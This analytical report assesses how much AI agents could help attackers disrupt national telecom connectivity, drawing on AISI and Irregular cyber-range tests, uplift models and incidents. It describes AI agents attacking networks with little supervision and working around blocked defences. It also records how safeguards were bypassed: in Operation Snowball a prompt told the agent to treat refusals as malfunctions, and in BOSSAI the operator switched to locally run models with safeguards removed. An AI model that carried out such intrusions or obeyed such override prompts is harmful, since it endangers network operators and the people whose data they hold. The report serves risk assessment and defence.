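GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Results this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, because a model that succeeded 75% of the time would succeed in 12 runs in a row only about 3% of the time.

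GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Both models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the systems they faced, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

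*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the long list of limitations that AISI published. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with the models. The security software worked automatically, but no security team watched the network, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later.

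A misconfigured router in the range gave the agents another advantage by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In a real attack, that first break-in can take a long time, as it did at Kyivstar. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what an agent can do inside a company network than of how easily it can get in.

Zero Energy also differed from real networks in ways that could have made attacks easier or harder. It was small, had no real users or cloud services, and contained none of the old systems that companies tend to accumulate. Forgotten old machines are often easy targets, while cloud services can add new weaknesses and better monitoring. AISI also noted that the agents might have done better with improved supporting software, larger budgets or a person guiding them.

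### What counts as a hardened target?

AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened, meaning it had many of the protections security specialists recommend. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current, commercially available software and hardware, with no weaknesses planted for the test. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The ratings were predictions of difficulty, and Astra's higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests they were rough. Neither model solved any challenge rated "elite", the top category.

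The two results are compatible. An agent attacking a network can look for the weakest connection between dozens of services, and it could succeed at Zero Energy without breaking every product there. An Irregular challenge gives the agent one security objective on a real product, which may have no weakness the agent can find. A company can buy well-made products and still connect them badly, as AISI accidentally did with its router.

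OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest risk level for hacking, if the model has either of two abilities. The first is producing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI said that the Zero Energy results supported it for both models. Those results are much better evidence for the second ability than for the first, which Irregular's elite challenges come closer to testing.

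Irregular also tested longer, multi-stage operations in which an agent has to plan and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios. But it scored 52% on evasion tasks, close to the older model's 51%. This weakness is relevant to attacks on operators because the intruders at Kyivstar had to remain inside for months before they did any damage. An agent that is good at breaking in but hides no better than the older model would have more trouble doing the same.

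### How far behind are models that anyone can download?

OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests, watch how customers use its models and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, gives up most of that control. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models gives some warning of when attackers can use a given level of skill without restrictions.

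In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Part of that estimate came from short, narrow tasks, on which one Chinese open-weight model matched closed models released four months earlier and another matched one released five months earlier. AISI warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

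In July, the British and American governments' testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored well below the leading models on The Last Ones, a network attack test. In a separate NIST test of writing attacks on software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a program in 41 samples, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. In December, AISI reported that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger protections than The Last Ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro four months later, in October, and published its weights in November. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost of a successful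 run with Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights. If so, the model still kept enough general ability to match Mythos 5. It also refused none of AISI's tasks, although AISI had not changed the model's safeguards.

If the gap remains at four to seven months, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. This estimate is extrapolated from only a few comparisons. Criminals may not need to wait that long, because an older or cheaper model may already be good enough to attack a badly maintained network.

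### Operation Snowball

One such network belonged to a European telecom provider. An AI agent spent more than two weeks attacking the provider and 13 organisations it hosted, according to *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026). The security firm Malbear Labs discovered the campaign, named it Operation Snowball, and published its findings on November 8, 2026. Malbear found more than 70 transcripts of the agent's sessions, along with reports the agent had written, in a working folder that the attacker had left open to the internet.

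The agent used DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese AI model, with a very long prompt that told it to treat any refusal as a malfunction. The transcripts contained no refusals. The human operator picked the range of addresses to attack, put three machines off limits and asked follow-up questions about the agent's list of weaknesses. Other messages were as short as "Go on" or "Stop". By Malbear's account, the operator left the break-in to the AI and occasionally checked its progress.

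The agent worked out its own route through the network. It got in through a software flaw that the manufacturer had fixed in August, then used two older flaws, catalogued in 2013 and 2020. When security software blocked one of its attempts, it changed its approach without asking its operator, and it wrote a replacement for a program that a defence had blocked.

According to Malbear, the transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details, private cryptographic keys and a healthcare organisation's directory data. The agent's own reports also list subscriber billing records, millions of patient records and about 80 backups from a system that monitored the provider's business customers. The patient records were in a database that still had its default password.

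These reports are weaker evidence than the transcripts because a model may record a failed step as a success. Malbear's post doesn't state whether the firm checked the claims with any victim, which data left the network, or whether the agent broke into all 13 organisations. Malbear thought the operator was probably from China but did not link the campaign to a government.

Mascellino mentions no control of routing equipment and no loss of service. The monitoring backups are the closest thing in the account to the management plane, the systems an operator uses to control its network. The backups might describe customers' equipment, but a copy of that information would not let anyone change how the equipment works.

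The provider could have prevented much of this with ordinary maintenance. Timely updates would have fixed at least the two older flaws, and changing the patient database's default password would have kept out anyone who tried it. A skilled person could have exploited all of these weaknesses without AI. The agent mainly supplied labour, since its operator could leave it to work for days and then read the results.

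Malbear found this campaign only because the attacker was careless. More cautious attackers may also be using agents without leaving transcripts for anyone to find, and their methods and success rates could be quite different.

### The intrusion that Microsoft described

On December 1, 2026, Microsoft described what it called a "rapid, adaptive intrusion" at an unnamed internet provider. About seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered, the intruder was searching subscriber records, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The records contained names, addresses, telephone numbers, connection locations and identifiers for customers' equipment.

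The intruder also placed malicious programs on three other servers within 13 minutes. When the compromised machines couldn't connect directly to a server outside the network, the intruder found an indirect way within minutes. The intruder did much of the work in parallel, collecting data while spreading to new machines. Microsoft called the techniques "largely familiar". The pace was unusual, as was the way the intruder used each failure to choose the next attempt.

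Microsoft linked the intrusion to AI because the compromised machines had contacted a server running the control panel of an AI platform designed for authorised security testing. Microsoft cautioned that this does not show how the intruder performed each action or divided the work with the AI. The fast, parallel activity is consistent with an agent, but a skilled person with ready-made scripts can also run several tasks at once. The Snowball transcripts are much better evidence of what an AI agent did by itself.

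The platform's owner discontinued it in late November because attackers were abusing it. By then, this intruder was already moving to a modified version of another AI attack framework, so this probably made little difference in this case.

The actions Microsoft lists took place on servers and in databases. Microsoft says the intruder changed "routes" after failures, but this appears to mean the paths of the intruder's own connections inside the provider, not BGP routes. The intruder also wrote a program for managing network equipment and tested it against a simulated reply. This suggests some interest in the management plane but does not show that the intruder controlled a router. As Microsoft describes it, the intrusion was aimed at collecting data.

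### What large operators report

The largest American operators have seen more attempts of this kind, but no increase in successful ones. Sabin (2026), in *America's telecom giants are holding off AI hackers*, interviewed security chiefs at AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile, Lumen and the equipment maker Ericsson. Comcast has seen more attempted intrusions since autonomous hacking tools spread. Its security team used to search for possible intruders once or twice a day, but did so 13 times on one day in November 2026. T-Mobile has noticed more activity from less skilled hackers with powerful AI tools.

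The heads of security at Comcast and AT&T said they had not seen a matching rise in successful intrusions at their companies. Many of the attacks are still crude, and older defences such as stronger login checks continue to stop them. Ericsson's product security chief said he had received relatively few reports of autonomous AI attacks on mobile networks.

These statements deserve some weight, because the companies see attacks that outsiders don't. But operators also want to reassure customers and investors, and they can only report the intrusions they have found. These are some of the best-funded operators in the world, so their experience may be a poor guide to what happens at a small provider with a handful of security staff.

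The number of software flaws that AI is finding is a larger problem for telecom operators than incidents are. "The part that is killing us is not incidents: It is the vulnerabilities," said Comcast's Noopur Davis. Two years ago, T-Mobile mobilised teams across the company for an especially urgent flaw about once a year. It now does so once or twice a month, and it is installing security fixes even during the holiday season, when it normally freezes changes to avoid disruption.

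More frequent changes also give operators more chances to cause an outage themselves, as Rogers did. T-Mobile already uses AI to predict whether an update to network equipment could cause one. Sabin doesn't report how accurate those predictions are.

The NCSC has reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents at organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC covers organisations of all kinds, many with much weaker defences than the American operators, which may explain why its account appears to differ from theirs. It said that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new and that established security practices could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Neither the NCSC nor the operators gave figures for successful intrusions, so their rates can't be compared.

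The NCSC also found that the AI frameworks attackers use are noisy and therefore easy to detect, which fits Irregular's flat scores on evasion. It warned that this could change if developers design the frameworks for stealth. The frameworks already work faster and search more thoroughly than a human attacker working without them, and they cost little to run on many targets at once.

### What the tests leave out

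The descriptions of AISI's ranges mention no carrier routers, BGP sessions or connections to other operators. The three discoveries that Irregular describes in detail involve a database, a web browser and a phone. Tests on company networks are still relevant, because telecom operators also have offices, employee accounts and directories, and Kyivstar's intruders came through those. But success at Zero Energy means gaining administrative control of the research company's Windows systems. An intruder who got that far in a real operator might still have to find the equipment that carries traffic, get access to it and understand how it works.

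Live routing would be harder to simulate because the effect of a false route depends on how other networks and their engineers respond. Those responses were one reason the reach of the Softaculous hijack kept changing. A realistic test would need many simulated networks with different owners, contracts and filters, along with people who notice a strange route and call one another.

Defenders would probably change the results most. If a security team had a 10% chance each hour (an invented figure) of finding and removing an agent, an agent that needed 5.3 hours, as in GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, would finish undiscovered about 57% of the time. That chance would fall to about 20% at the model's median of 15.4 hours, and to close to 1% at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours. The test range had no defenders, so all of these runs count as successes. A real agent could also slow down to avoid attention,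 which would lower its risk of discovery each hour but give defenders more time to find it.

Some tests do include an opponent. The security company Alias Robotics set attacking agents against its own automated defender, which could change a network's rules during an attack. The company's paper *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. The company promotes this kind of defence, so it has an interest in the result. The range is also too wide to predict how a particular operator would do. Davis, at Comcast, thinks reliable automated response could still be about a year away.

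Cooling Tower partly tests whether agents can attack physical systems, using a simulated industrial plant. A model completed it in three of ten attempts. However, the plant has little in common with the cables, power supplies and base stations of a telecom network, so the result doesn't show that an agent could damage that equipment or overcome the safety mechanisms and manual controls that engineers would use to protect it.

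No published test appears to combine carrier equipment, routing between independent networks, and engineers defending against the attack. The industry does hold defence exercises, and Sabin met the security chiefs at one that AT&T and the company SimSpace hosted in Washington, where teams earned extra points for sharing information with competitors. She reports no results for AI agents, but such an exercise could be adapted to measure how well they attack an operator with human defenders.

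The tests also provide little evidence of uplift, the difference AI makes to a particular attacker. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a person attacking Zero Energy. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol show only that newer models are better than an older one. For The Last Ones, AISI estimated how long an expert would need, but a beginner might never finish, and an experienced team might find a quicker way. To measure uplift, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without an agent and record how many succeeded, how long they took and how often defenders caught them. For an attack on a country's connectivity, they would also need to measure how long users stayed offline after the operator's engineers began to respond, which none of these tests does.

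## Which parts of a country-scale disruption could AI agents automate?

No published test has covered an AI agent carrying out a whole attack on a country's connectivity, so estimates of how much agents could help have to consider each kind of work separately. In real intrusions, agents have gathered information and broken into operators' systems. Nobody has published evidence of an agent disrupting routing, keeping a network down while engineers try to repair it, or damaging telecom equipment.

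### How strong is the evidence for each kind of work?

In the table below, "field" means someone has published evidence of AI doing this work in a real attack. "Tests" means the evidence comes only from exercises, and "not shown" means there is no public evidence of either kind. The last column gives our confidence in that grade, not the chance that an attack would succeed. The rows aren't stages of a plan, and many past outages involved only one. Salt Typhoon, which appears twice, is a hacking group linked to the Chinese government that spied on telecom companies.

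| Kind of work | Historical precedent | Evidence of AI ability | What still limits the attacker | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering public information | Researchers mapped transit and cables from public data | Field | Operators rarely publish their spare capacity, contracts or shared equipment | High |
| Entering an operator | Kyivstar, Salt Typhoon | Field | Prompt updates and strong login checks | High for weakly defended operators, low for well-defended ones |
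| Understanding an unfamiliar network | Kyivstar's intruders spent months inside | Field for servers and databases, tests for better-protected company networks, not shown for carrier equipment | Specialised equipment, and staff who may notice the exploration | Moderate |
| Affecting routing | Pakistan Telecom, Softaculous, Orange España | Not shown | Other networks' filters, and engineers who can replace a bad route | Moderate |
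| Acting at several operators at once | Government shutdowns, Salt Typhoon (for spying) | Field for many unrelated break-ins, not shown for coordinated disruption | Operators have different equipment and defences, and can warn each other | Moderate |
| Keeping service down during repair | Kyivstar, for several days | Not shown | Engineers can disconnect systems, visit sites and rebuild | Moderate |
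| Physical damage | Cable cuts and power failures, a failed attempt on Kyivstar's base stations | Tests on a simulated industrial plant, not shown for telecom equipment | Software can't reach a cable on the seabed, and equipment has manual controls | High for cables, low for remotely controlled equipment |

The evidence that AI can help attackers is strongest for gathering information, where its help probably matters least. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Some attackers used it to look up known software flaws or to research an organisation's staff and systems. An agent can do this research in minutes, but a competent person could do it in days, and neither can find information that operators haven't published.

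The evidence on break-ins grew quickly in late 2026. Britain could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's November announcement, *Cyber chief*. Later that month, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Four succeeded, including two of the three that targeted operators of critical infrastructure, but no major disruption was reported. The Swiss agency did not name the victims, so it is unclear whether any of them was a telecom operator. Four in five is not a reliable success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation that blocks an attack may never learn that an agent was behind it.

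The "not shown" grade for routing needs the most careful reading, because it reflects a lack of tests and doesn't mean that agents would fail. Getting other networks to keep accepting a bad announcement would be harder than making one.

Someone trying to cut off a country would need to act at a few particular operators at once, and breaking into many other organisations would not help. Italy's national incident response team has seen AI agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours, according to The Hacker News, but mass campaigns like these can succeed with whichever victims happen to have a weakness.

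### How uplift models combine the steps

Several research groups have built models to estimate how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from one type of attack as:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The uplift is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. AI could increase any of the three terms.

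Most attacks involve several steps that must all succeed. The models treat these as an AND gate and multiply their chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each term is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have already succeeded. Where an attacker could complete a step by either of two independent methods, the models use an OR gate instead, with a combined chance of A + B − AB. For example, chances of 0.3 and 0.2 combine to 0.44.

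The table below applies the AND gate to an attack with four required steps. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| AI improves the two easier steps | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6% |
| The two easier steps never fail | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 2% |

In the second row, AI makes the attacker much better at half of the steps, and the chance of success roughly triples, but the attack still fails more than 98% of the time. Even perfect performance on the easier steps can't raise the chance of success above 2%, because the other two steps limit it. A model that does very well on a test of an easy step may therefore barely change the risk. This is why Rodriguez and colleagues recommend identifying the stages that attackers find hardest and testing whether AI makes those easier.

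Judgements about bottlenecks can go out of date quickly. In early 2025, the Google model tested in the same paper solved 11 of 50 security challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones, and Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale. By the end of 2026, agents were taking over well-protected practice networks from start to finish. Some work that would have had a chance of 0.2 in such a table two years ago may now have a chance of 0.9, at least where nobody is defending the network.

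### Why low odds offer limited comfort

A 1.6% chance of success is for one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

Suppose that attackers without AI could make ten attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success. They would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If AI raises the chance per attempt to 1.6% and reduces the resources each attempt takes enough to allow 50 attempts, the overall chance is about 56%. The chance per attempt triples, but the overall chance rises elevenfold, mostly because of the extra attempts.

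However, this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the fourth step depends on whether an operator has a particular weakness, and there is a 10% chance that it does. If the weakness is there, 50 attempts will almost certainly succeed. If it isn't, every attempt will fail. The overall chance is then about 10% rather than 56%. Repeated attempts help an attacker much more with steps that depend on luck or a momentary mistake than with steps that depend on how the operator built its network.

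The chance of a national outage also depends on how many operators an attacker must disable and whether those operators share a system. Suppose the 1.6% is the chance of disabling one operator, and a national outage requires disabling three. If the three attacks are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is about four in a million. But if all three operators depend on one system, and the attacker has the same 1.6% chance of disabling it, the chance of a national outage is 1.6%, nearly 4,000 times higher. Most countries are probably somewhere between these extremes, so uncertainty about how much their operators depend on shared systems could change the result far more than any plausible error in estimating an agent's skill.

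Steps within one attack can also be linked. A stolen administrator's account might be enough to complete two of them. If the fourth step has a 0.1 chance of success on average but 0.5 for an attacker who has already succeeded at the second, the calculation should use 0.5, which raises the original total from 0.5% to 2.5%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages. They also describe their inputs as their own assumptions rather than measurements, so the model is more useful for showing what needs measuring than for predicting harm.

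### What the models found

The most detailed attempt so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, and their collaborators. The paper models nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. It splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries, and estimates each input at different levels of AI ability.

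With the best AI available in October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four inputs consistently caused most of the increase, and AI did not generally help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. In the espionage scenario, expected harm fell because small decreases in several inputs had a large combined effect. The reasoning behind those decreases was that AI tools of the time could mislead or hinder an elite team, although part of the fall came from how the estimates treated uncertainty.

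Two scenarios covered skilled attackers disrupting infrastructure, one at a small facility and one at a large one. Better AI drew relatively more attackers to large facilities, but the number of successful attacks grew less there than at small facilities. This fits the idea that AI makes ambitious targets more tempting before it makes them much easier to attack.

These results warrant a good deal of caution. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make estimates, and the nine who accepted assessed only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model played the part of five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which the AI model also assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much higher, in some cases more than ten times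 as high. The risk models also leave out any improvement in defences.

None of the nine scenarios is a national telecom outage. The infrastructure scenarios concern sites such as power and water plants, while the study places communications companies among the targets for spying. This kind of model would also be hard to apply to a small group cutting off a country. Murray and colleagues point out that if a type of attacker has never carried out a type of attack, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of uplift still gives zero. A forecaster would instead have to guess the absolute number of attempts and their chance of success, with almost no history to go on.

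### States that already have access

Salt Typhoon shows how much a capable state could do before AI agents were useful. The group broke into at least nine large American telecom and broadband companies, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), and hundreds of companies worldwide, according to *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (SC Media, 2026). It sought phone records and intelligence on senior officials. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations a smear.

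Press reports from 2024 said that the intruders had been inside undetected for more than a year. They controlled a powerful network management account that lacked a second login step, and they could reach more than 100,000 routers from one operator's equipment. If those reports are right, a state had already gained access to a major operator's management plane, which is usually the part of an attack on connectivity that takes the most effort. No published account attributes any of this to AI or describes an attempt to cut anyone off.

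An intruder with enough access to spy on a network still has more work to do before they can cause an outage. At Kyivstar, about six months passed between the break-in and what investigators thought was full access. A spy needs to reach only the systems that hold interesting records, while someone who wants to stop service has to understand what would fail and how quickly engineers could restore it. But a state with years of access and a large staff can work that out without AI.

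T-Mobile largely avoided a widespread breach because it detected the intruders early. After months of looking for suspicious activity, its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues went to a data centre and cut the cable of a compromised system. A faster intruder would be harder to find, but once it was found, staff could disconnect the compromised system just as easily.

A better-informed government might have prevented some of this. Gallagher reports that a study commissioned by the US cybersecurity agency warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks, but the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to impose mandatory security standards before the intrusions. However, two former officials told Gallagher that the intruders used a prominent weakness described in the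 study only for some early reconnaissance, not to get into the networks. Fixing that weakness alone would probably not have kept them out, although broader standards might have.

States can also gain access to another country's networks through commercial operations, without hacking. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a House investigation which found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite official crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This doesn't prove that the company took part, since networks routinely carry traffic for customers they know little about. Commercial access of this kind depends on contracts and regulation, so AI has no bearing on it.

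For a leading state, AI would mostly add capacity. The same specialists could watch more networks, and agents could do the tedious work of reading settings and records and could find more software flaws. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, said that AI tools raise the likelihood of large-scale exploitation when "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" use them, according to The Record. This suggests that the tools are still more useful to experts.

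AI agents may make a larger difference to states that have a motive but few specialists. A government that could previously staff one serious operation might now manage several. There is no public evidence that a government has used agents this way against a telecom network, but the possibility follows from the drop in specialist labor each operation needs. Discussions that compare only superpowers with amateurs tend to leave it out.

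### Criminals and small groups

Small groups start with much less, so AI can change more of what they do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites two cases reported by Anthropic in which AI replaced skills that used to take years to learn. In one, people with no expertise in cryptography sold ransomware. In the other, North Korean operatives with minimal coding ability held engineering jobs at large American companies.

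*BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation by Acronis, describes a lone operator who built a system of 12 AI agents with different roles and used it to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included banks, universities, military systems and emergency services. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency service providers, where the operator stole medical and personal data.

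That is a wide reach for one person, but the confirmed breaches were few compared with the number of targets. Commercial AI models helped build the system but repeatedly refused to look for or exploit weaknesses, and some asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator switched to locally run models with their safeguards removed. These were less capable, made frequent mistakes and produced more data than one person could handle. The operator had told the agents to work without asking questions, and they skipped a military base because they judged it outside their task.

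Some of these problems may no longer apply. Acronis published its findings on November 4. Later that month, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as a leading closed model from June and refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. Someone building the same system today could use a much better model, but would need much more expensive computers to run it.

AI attack tools built around the models are spreading too. According to the Swiss agency, the number freely available online nearly doubled between October and late November 2026. But Martin reports that the NCSC said these tools give a typical attacker no new capability. Small groups can now do more of what they could already do, which has never included taking a whole country offline.

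A criminal group that broke into a large operator would still have to understand the equipment that carries its traffic, and might have to do the same at several other companies without anyone noticing. AI could supply some of the missing knowledge, but there is no public evidence of how far it would get a beginner. Small groups probably gain more than leading states in relative terms because they start with so little. States remain much more likely to be able to cause a national outage.

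### Who would want a national outage?

Governments have caused most national outages themselves, and they don't need hackers or AI to do it. The most obvious outside attacker is a state at war with the target. Ukraine linked the attack on Kyivstar, which came nearly two years into Russia's full-scale invasion, to Russian military intelligence.

Even a hostile state has reasons not to cause an outage. Salt Typhoon's access was valuable because people kept making phone calls, and an outage would have ended the spying. It would also have alerted the operators to the intrusion and invited retaliation. A state in this position might prefer to wait, but it can change its mind much faster than an operator can find and remove an intruder.

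Criminals usually want money, and a national outage is a poor way to make it. Thieves who hijack routes need their victims' customers to be online. An extortionist can demand a ransom by threatening one operator's business, and gains little from cutting off its competitors as well. A nationwide outage would also bring in the police and intelligence services of several countries. Someone at a rival company paid for the attacks on Lonestar in Liberia, so commercial motives do exist, but the aim there was to hurt one competitor.

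Political groups may want attention more than lasting damage. For some of them, a plausible claim of responsibility is nearly as good as an attack, as APT IRAN's claim about AT&T suggests. Groups that want to cause chaos for its own sake are probably rare, and they have usually lacked the skill. AI could matter most for these groups, because they already have the motive.

Outages can also be accidental. Most of the largest routing incidents were mistakes, and an agent inside an operator's network could make one. The BOSSAI operator gave the agents too much freedom, and they wandered from their task. An agent looking only for customer records could overload or change a system that customers depend on. The Hacker News reports that Britain's NCSC has already seen AI-assisted attacks cause downtime on internet-facing services. Nobody has linked a telecom outage to this kind of mistake, but one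 could happen without a motive or much skill, and the number of agents inside operators' networks appears to be growing.

### The case for large uplift

Speed is the most direct advantage agents offer attackers. The Kyivstar intruders were inside for about seven months. If a security team searches its whole network once a month, an intruder who stays that long would face about seven searches, while one who needs only a week would avoid the search entirely about three times out of four. According to Italy's incident response team, agents adjust their actions within seconds when something fails. Sabin reports that AI systems for stopping attacks and fixing flaws lag behind those for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, writes that the FBI now wants organisations to contain largely automated attacks automatically.

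The Kyivstar intruders, however, may have spent much of their time waiting for an opportunity or for orders rather than doing technical work. Nobody outside the group knows. Fast activity is also easier to spot. An agent that tries hundreds of things in an hour gives an alert security team hundreds of chances to notice it, so speed helps most against operators that aren't watching.

Agents can also help attackers by working on many targets at once for very little money, while a human team has to choose among them. This could remove a serious staff shortage for an attacker who needs access to several operators in the same country. Even a low success rate could produce a few useful break-ins.

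Large operators have not seen this happen so far. AT&T and Comcast have seen no rise in successful intrusions to match the rise in attempts, and T-Mobile's Mark Clancy told Sabin that "the outcomes really haven't changed". Parallel attacks are most effective when many targets share a simple weakness, and the largest operators have fixed most of those. The evidence is weaker for small operators, which nobody has surveyed in the same way. Large operators' success may not last, because the security chiefs Sabin interviewed expect the next generation of tools to be harder to block.

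The third argument concerns software flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says Britain faces the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents because AI can now find and exploit old flaws at a scale that was once unimaginable (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, the operating system on which much of the world's network equipment runs, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. T-Mobile's researchers have found ways to exploit weaknesses that weren't practical to exploit before. A flaw in widely used equipment would be especially serious because it could affect several operators at once.

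But defenders can find the same flaws and fix them for everyone. When Horne gave this warning on November 3, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but those attacks used old weaknesses, so the many new flaws had probably contributed little to them.

Attackers may have time to exploit a flaw between the release of a fix and its installation. They can use the fix to find the flaw, and operators can't always install it quickly, because updating a core router can itself cause an outage. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems that lack the latest fixes. Of the three arguments, this one has the least support in the record of attacks so far, but if correct, it would matter most to the odds of an attack on several operators at once.

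### The case for small uplift

The best argument for small uplift is that an outage has to last to do serious harm, and losing a country's connection for 20 minutes is a minor disruption. Engineers at an operator know their own network, can enter its buildings and can ask other companies for help. They can also disconnect whatever the attacker is using. Nobody has shown that an AI agent can keep them from restoring service, and this may be one of the hard steps that keep the total low in the four-step calculation. Operators can also use AI to find a fault faster. Rogers needed 14 hours to identify the cause of its outage, and an assistant that could read that night's changes might have shortened this considerably.

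An attacker can prolong an outage without being present during the repair. Kyivstar's engineers spent days rebuilding what the intruders had already destroyed. Repair time depends on the engineers' skill and on how much damage the attacker does before anyone notices. Agents could therefore make outages longer if they shorten the time between a break-in and the damage.

Physical limits also favour the defenders. Some of the longest outages followed damage to cables, which an AI agent can't physically inflict. It also can't stop a repair ship or prevent a technician from replacing a router. An attacker who wanted to damage cables would need people and equipment in the right place, and AI would be of little help with either.

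Disruption caused through software can still require physical work. Rogers and Optus had to send staff to sites after faults that involved no physical damage, and if the second wave of the attack on Kyivstar had succeeded, crews could have faced months of manual repairs. The number of trained people who can travel to sites limits the operator's recovery, just as the lack of people on the ground limits the attacker.

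The last argument is that few people who could cut off a country want to. The record supports this, since Salt Typhoon had extensive access and appears to have used it only for spying. This is a reasonable explanation for why attackers so rarely cause national outages, and better AI does not by itself give anyone a new reason to attack.

But AI can affect how strong a motive an attacker needs. A country needs a very good reason to spend millions and occupy its best hackers for a year, while someone might launch an attack on a whim if it cost a few hundred dollars. Lack of motive also offers less protection as more groups become capable of an attack. If one in a thousand capable groups would attack, ten such groups probably include none that would, but two thousand probably include a couple. Nobody knows the real proportion, and past restraint by a handful of states is very weak evidence of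 it.

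## Which routing protections would still work against automated attackers?

Networks have several ways to reject false routes, and AI agents threaten some of them much more than others. A protection is robust if it does not rely on attackers being slow, few or unskilled. Comparing every announcement with a signed record is robust because a router applies the same check however many false routes it receives. Attackers could more easily overwhelm engineers who coordinate by phone, since calls take time and each engineer can deal with only a few problems at once.

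A robust protection can still have gaps, and it helps only where networks use it. The table applies the test to the main protections.

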